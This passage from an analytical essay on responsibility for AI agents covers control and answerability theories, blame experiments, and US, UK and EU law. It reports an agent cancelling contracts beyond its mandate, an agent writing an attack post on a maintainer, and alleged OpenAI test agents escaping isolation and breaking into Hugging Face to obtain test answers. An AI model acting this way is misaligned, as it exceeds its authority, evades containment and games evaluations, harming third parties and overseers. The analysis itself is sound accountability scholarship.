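The manager could instead give a narrower instruction, such as "Order from these three suppliers, spend no more than $5,000 at a time, never change a contract, and ask about anything else". This could satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions if the manager had tested whether the agent obeyed it and knew what the login allowed. "Keep costs down" applies to many situations that the manager never considered. In those situations, tracking depends on the model's judgement, which perhaps nobody understands well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Tracing is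 even harder when an agent rewrites its own instructions, because the person who wrote the originals may no longer know what the agent is following.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept less than perfect reliability, with a threshold that depends on the purpose. They also suggest changing the surroundings so that difficult situations do not arise, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent is a login that cannot cancel contracts, which is more dependable than an instruction not to cancel them.

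These conditions describe how to keep control of a system, but not who should be held responsible when control fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closer to settling this with the example of a pilot who, before relying on a cockpit system, should check, or have others check, that it will allow them to do what they ought to do. The designers have a duty to make that check possible. By the same reasoning, the manager should have found out what the login allowed. If the settings page listed only "orders", much of the fault would lie with whoever built the page.

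### Answerability by role

An organisation could also be answerable simply because of its role. It chose to use the agent, expected to benefit from it, and can change its settings or switch it off. An outsider can do none of these things and usually cannot see who gave which order. So it is fairer for the organisation to explain the act and put things right than for the outsider to bear the loss, even if people there did little of the steering. A hobbyist who runs an agent alone has the same role.

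In the purchasing example, the company has to answer to the supplier whose contract it ended. The supplier doesn't need to prove that the manager ordered the cancellation, or know that the manager was asleep. Inside the company, the manager must explain the settings, and whoever allowed the agent to run unattended must explain that decision. Whether either of them deserves blame depends on what they knew and could have done.

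This seems unfair when the fault lies in the model. Suppose 500 companies have used the same purchasing agent for a year without trouble. On Wednesday the developer releases an update, and by Friday the new version has cancelled contracts at all of them, although the companies have changed nothing, including their settings.

The usual answer is that whoever is held responsible first does not have to bear the final cost. Each company can settle with its supplier and then claim the money back from the developer. The company is better placed than the supplier to make that claim because it has the agent's logs and a contract with the developer. If 500 customers might make such claims, the developer also has a strong reason to test its next update more carefully.

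This works only if the company can show that the update caused the cancellation, and if the developer can pay and is not protected by a disclaimer like the one in OpenClaw's licence. If the company recovers only $5,000 of its $30,000 loss, it bears the other $25,000 of the cost of someone else's mistake. That may be unfair between the company and the developer, but it is still better than leaving the supplier to pay for a system it never chose to use.

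A developer can reimburse a company for damage, but the payment doesn't restore the reputation of a manager the company has already reprimanded. A manager who is answerable because of their role should therefore have to explain and repair the damage, and the company should reprimand them only if it finds that they were at fault.

### The relational view

Most of these arguments treat the manager, the developer and the agent as separate parties, each with its own share of control. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object to treating agency as something an individual has more or less of. They consider agency inseparable from accountability and, drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, argue that it is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent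 without either being wrong about how its software works.

A stronger version of this view would attribute the cancellation to the whole arrangement. The manager set the goal, an administrator provided the login, the model chose to cancel, and the supplier's website ended the contract without asking a person to confirm. A change in any of these could have saved the contract. This view explains the cancellation well and points to fixes, such as a confirmation message from the supplier to a named employee, that people might miss if they looked for one culprit.

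The relational view is less useful for deciding who should answer. An arrangement cannot apologise or pay $30,000, and everyone in it can blame someone else. Somebody has to answer on its behalf, and the company is the obvious choice because it put most of the arrangement together. So in practice, the relational view needs something like answerability by role.

Timaite and Castelle are themselves wary of spreading responsibility too widely. They criticise actor-network theory, a school of sociology that counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, for neglecting power and accountability. They also warn that companies may benefit from describing their products as agents, because this can shift blame to the software. The supplier might well judge the purchasing company less harshly if it wrote "our AI agent cancelled your contract" than if it wrote "we cancelled your contract", although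 both would be true.

Their objection to measuring agency applies to scales that assign a level of autonomy to a whole system. It is weaker against a record of who made each decision. To establish that the manager wrote the settings and the model chose to cancel, an investigator doesn't need to decide how much agency either had.

### How people assign blame

Journalists, jurors and managers may assign blame without any of these theories. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five online experiments with participants in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story about a person, an AI system and the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how much it had caused the losses and how much it was to blame. The ratings were separate,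 so the parties' scores did not have to add up to 100.

The table gives average blame ratings from two of the experiments. A different group read each version of the story, with just over 50 people per group in the first three rows and about 80 per group in the last two.

| What happened in the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not included |
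| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 | Not included |
| The user mentioned wanting money, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not included |
| The user ordered the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asked for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

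Participants blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the method itself. It made almost no difference whether the user had asked for money or had only mentioned wanting some. Causality ratings followed a similar pattern, averaging 82 for the user and 62 for the AI when the user ordered the hacking, but 51 and 80 when the user only asked for money.

The case in the last row is the closest to a hybrid actor. The user made a vague request and went grocery shopping, although the developer said it expected users to supervise the system continuously. This user still got less blame than the one in the second row, whose story did not mention supervision or a developer. The small drop in blame for the AI could be due to chance.

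These participants did not treat the user as a moral crumple zone, but the experiment differs from Elish's cases. The story described the developer's failure clearly from the start, whereas early news reports of an accident may focus on the operator. The user was also a member of the public, not a pilot or an employee whose job was to supervise the system, so people might judge a purchasing manager more harshly.

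In another experiment, the roles were reversed: an AI asked a man to generate money, and he decided to hack the bank. Participants blamed him more than the AI that had made the same choice, with average blame ratings of 94 for the man and 74 for the AI.

When the story divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money was also lower, averaging 28 instead of 50. The user's request was the same in both versions, but only the original explained why the user wanted the money, which might account for some of the difference.

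Other studies have had mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite two that Edmond Awad co-authored, in which people blamed automated vehicles more than humans. They also cite a study set in agriculture in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision. The setting evidently matters, so the figures from the bank story may not apply to other kinds of agent.

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold humans responsible. But Matthias argued that holding humans responsible would be unfair, not that people would stop doing it. Survey results can help predict how a jury or the public will react, but they don't show that the reaction is justified. A blame rating of 74 for the AI doesn't mean that software can deserve blame.

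The difference between 28 and 50 is a good reason not to rely on intuition alone. Whether a user deserves blame cannot depend on whether the story describes the software as one system or two. An investigator who wrote "the model and its ordering tool" instead of "the purchasing agent" might make readers more lenient towards the manager without changing any facts.

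## Who answers in law

Under US contract law, the purchasing company would probably be liable to its supplier for the cancelled contract whether or not the manager had ordered the cancellation. If the agent had broken into the supplier's computers, a criminal case against the manager would depend almost entirely on whether the manager had ordered it. In most legal questions about hybrid actors, whether a person gave the order matters more than in the contract case but less than in the criminal one. Some of the rules are less than a year old.

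### Blaming the AI

In California, a defendant in a civil case can no longer use the defense that the AI acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and is section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it applies to an agent's operator as well as the model's developer.

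Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared it would keep out any evidence about the AI, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025).

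Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim. The law mainly rules out a defence that, as far as the committee knew, had never succeeded.

If Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator could not use the defence that the agent wrote the post by itself. But the operator could argue that nobody would expect a bug-fixing agent to attack a maintainer, and Shambaugh could reply by pointing to the instruction not to stand down. Both of the operator's arguments rely on much the same facts, so a judge would have to decide when "the agent surprised me" is a banned defence and when it is evidence about foreseeability. A sensible rule would count the operator's surprise only if a careful operator would have been surprised too.

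Air Canada tried a similar defence in a dispute over a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

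In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline's argument to imply that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The California committee's analysis quotes a news report that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the phrase is the tribunal member's summary of an argument the airline had not explained.

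This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. It also depended on the tribunal's finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had offered no information about what kind of system it was. A company with records of thorough testing might have a better defence. But the tribunal did not need to know whether an employee had written or approved the chatbot's answer, because the airline was responsible for it either way.

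### Contracts that nobody read

Software can commit a company to a contract with no employee involved at the time. The main US rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which enacts the model law's rule on automated contracts in that state, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

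The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. In one of their examples, which is very close to the purchasing agent, a computer issues a purchase order when it receives certain stock figures, and the order counts as the act of the computer's owner. They explained that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They also anticipated software that could rewrite its own instructions, and suggested that courts could interpret "electronic agent" accordingly if such software appeared.

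The rules on mistakes are narrower. The Massachusetts version is in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10*.

| Mistake | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent | The person can undo the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the person reports it promptly, returns what they received and has not benefited from it | A sole trader selling to the purchasing agent types $14 instead of $140, and the agent accepts without asking for confirmation |
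| The parties agreed on a check for errors, and only one of them used it | The party that used the check can undo the effect of an error that the other party would have caught | The company and its supplier both agreed to verify quantities, but the supplier skipped this when an order for 60 boxes arrived as 600 |
| Any other error | The contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply | The agent misreads a stock report and orders 600 boxes that nobody needs |

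The first rule protects people from other parties' agents, but it does not help an operator whose own agent makes a mistake. Under ordinary contract law, a party can generally escape a contract over its own mistake only if the other side caused the mistake, knew of it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Even then, a party that took the risk of the mistake has to bear it. A supplier has reason to question a small office's order for 60,000 boxes of paper, but an order for 600 may look like a normal bulk purchase.

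Lawyers disagree about whether these rules are adequate for AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points to long-standing statutes like these as the law that applies when an agent buys the wrong thing. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) presents the opposing view of Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. They think the legal system is unprepared for AI agents that make contracts at machine speed.

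The older rules settle whether a contract can exist, but they help less when agents act for both sides and something goes wrong. If the supplier's agent accepts a mistaken order for 60,000 boxes in half a second, a court would have to decide whether the supplier "had reason to know" of the mistake even though no person saw it.

### Dividing fault between a driver and a car

When a person and a machine both contribute to an injury, a jury may have to assign percentages of fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

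McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the claims against Tesla went to trial in federal court in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and said his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

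The jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) sets out. Tesla owed only its own share:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. The jury's division of fault did not reduce this sum. Tesla was therefore liable for about $243 million in total, nearly twice the full value of the losses, although the jury had assigned it only a third of the fault.

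The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the car did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Juries do not publish their reasons, but Marquette University Law School infers from the verdict that this one accepted both arguments. Before the trial, the judge had ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides, by contrast, was a bystander, and no carelessness by her or her boyfriend could explain why the car had left the road.

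The trial also included suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data its cars would normally keep. Tesla (2025) later argued that the court should not have admitted the evidence about data and that this evidence had prejudiced the jury. Tesla also asked the court to cap the punitive damages at about $128 million, three times the compensation it owed, or to remove them.

In a decision made public in February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber filed a brief in July 2026 urging that court to vacate the judgment, arguing that the verdict would in effect require carmakers to adopt non-standard features.

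On Chockler and Halpern's measure, McGee and Tesla would each score 1 if either McGee's attention or a better design would alone have prevented the crash. The jury's percentages instead divide the damages and reflect how badly each party behaved. The jury used no formula to reach 33 per cent, and another jury could have chosen 20 or 50 on the same evidence.

### Moving responsibility to a company in advance

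Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids part of this argument by setting out before a journey who answers for the driving. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure the vehicle continues to meet that standard. If it does not, a regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

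A person who sits in the driving seat while the system drives is a "user-in-charge". They generally cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or going through a red light. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance and whether passengers are wearing seat belts.

The handover works as follows:

1. The system issues a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set period.
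2. The vehicle continues to drive itself during that period, and the user keeps their immunity.
3. If the user takes control, they become the driver in law from that moment.
4. If the period ends and the user has not responded, the immunity ends anyway. The vehicle must still be able to deal safely with the lack of a response, for example by stopping.

These rules concern criminal liability. An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. It makes the insurer pay people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian can therefore be compensated without first proving whether the user or the software caused the crash.

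The 2024 Act would not have protected McGee. Autopilot required his constant attention, so a British court would have treated him as the driver throughout. The Act's protection is not fully available yet. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

No comparable rule exists for AI agents in general, but one could require the purchasing agent to alert the manager before ending a contract and allow, say, 12 hours for a reply. If the manager did not answer, the agent would have to leave the contract in place, because that is the safe outcome. Authorisation would be the difficult part, because an examiner can test a car on motorways, but an agent with a general login may attempt things that no examiner thought to test.

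### Duties and disclosure in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Its main rules on oversight and logging apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

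| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Provider | People must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| Human oversight (Article 26) | Deployer | The people assigned to oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
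| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Both | Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |

Of the requirements for human overseers, authority matters most for preventing empty approvals, because training alone does not give a clerk the power to refuse. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

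None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

Even then, the rules will not cover many hybrid actors. An agent that orders office supplies is unlikely to be high-risk, and someone who runs an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act. A hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have no duty under the Act to keep a log.

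A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult without the manufacturer's records, so the directive includes rules on disclosure:

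1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
3. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The defendant can try to rebut that presumption with other evidence.

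A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that cannot produce its logs therefore risks a presumption that an ordinary defendant might not face. But the directive does not itself require anyone to create logs, and a court can only order disclosure of evidence that exists.

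An injured person can recover the full amount from the manufacturer even if a third party, such as a careless operator, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer can then seek a contribution from the operator, so any dispute about who was steering is between those two and doesn't reduce the victim's compensation. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. So the purchasing company could not use it to recover $30,000, and Shambaugh could not use it for damage to his reputation. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect some developers of programs like OpenClaw.

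### When nobody ordered the harm

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may test how far a company is legally responsible for agents it was supposed to contain. In July, AI agents based on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intrusion exposed five customer datasets and appeared to be an attempt to get answers to a test.

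On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

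These are allegations, made "on information and belief", and the court has yet to rule on them. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. His complaint may be fair, but it could also help the state, because if the labs had identified the problem before July, it is harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

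In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and traces it to decisions about which models to test, where to test them and how closely to watch. Its case therefore does not depend on finding a person who ordered the attack. In the terms used to break down an episode, the state is suing over the configuration and the lack of supervision. AB 316 may have little effect on the outcome. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and it is unclear how that applies when the state sues on the public's behalf. Even if the law does apply, OpenAI could dispute foreseeability.

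California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties for the two defendants would total only $400,000. The court could instead count, for example, the misleading statements or the people who received them. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order on how it may test its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

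### The purchasing agent in court

Wednesday's 40 orders bind the company, and would have even if the manager had never clicked "approve". The agent sent Thursday's cancellation through the company's login, so a US court would probably treat it as the company's act too. The company owes the cancellation fee if the contract allowed cancellation for a fee, and damages for breach if it did not. A supplier does not generally have to prove that a breach was deliberate or careless. In either case, the company owes the $30,000 whether or not the manager ordered the cancellation.

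The manager's part matters more if the company tries to recover the money from the agent's developer. If the manager had ordered the cancellation, the company would have almost no case. If the agent chose to cancel, the company's best chance is to rely on a promise in its contract with the developer, provided no disclaimer overrides it. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. If a California court did allow one, AB 316 would prevent the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the developer could still point to the unrestricted login and the missing rule on contracts. If a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on the company, the company would recover $12,000 of its $30,000.

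For other kinds of claim, an order may be irrelevant or decisive:

| Legal question | Does it matter whether a person directed the act? |
|---|---|
| Is a company bound by its agent's purchase? | Rarely. Using the agent is usually enough. |
| Did a deployer meet its oversight and logging duties under the AI Act? | No. The duties apply before anything goes wrong. |
| Is a manufacturer liable for a defective product in the EU? | Only indirectly. An order may show that the product worked as intended, or that something else caused the damage. |
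| Was the operator negligent? | It changes what the plaintiff must prove. Without an order, the case is about careless instructions, permissions or supervision. |
| Did the operator defame someone? | Often. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is hard if the operator never saw it. A private person generally has to prove only negligence. |
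| Did the operator commit a crime such as computer intrusion? | Usually. The main US offences require intentional or knowing conduct. |

A civil plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove a charge beyond reasonable doubt. Shambaugh put the chance that MJ Rathbun's operator directed or approved the post at 20 per cent, so by his estimate a claim that depended on the operator having done so would fail. A claim that the operator was careless would be stronger, because the operator has admitted to leaving the agent largely unsupervised.

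He would first have to find out whom to sue. US courts can order a platform to hand over what it knows about an anonymous account holder, but many require the plaintiff to show first that the claim has some merit. Once the operator was a party to the case, the court could order them to produce any messages to the agent that they had kept.
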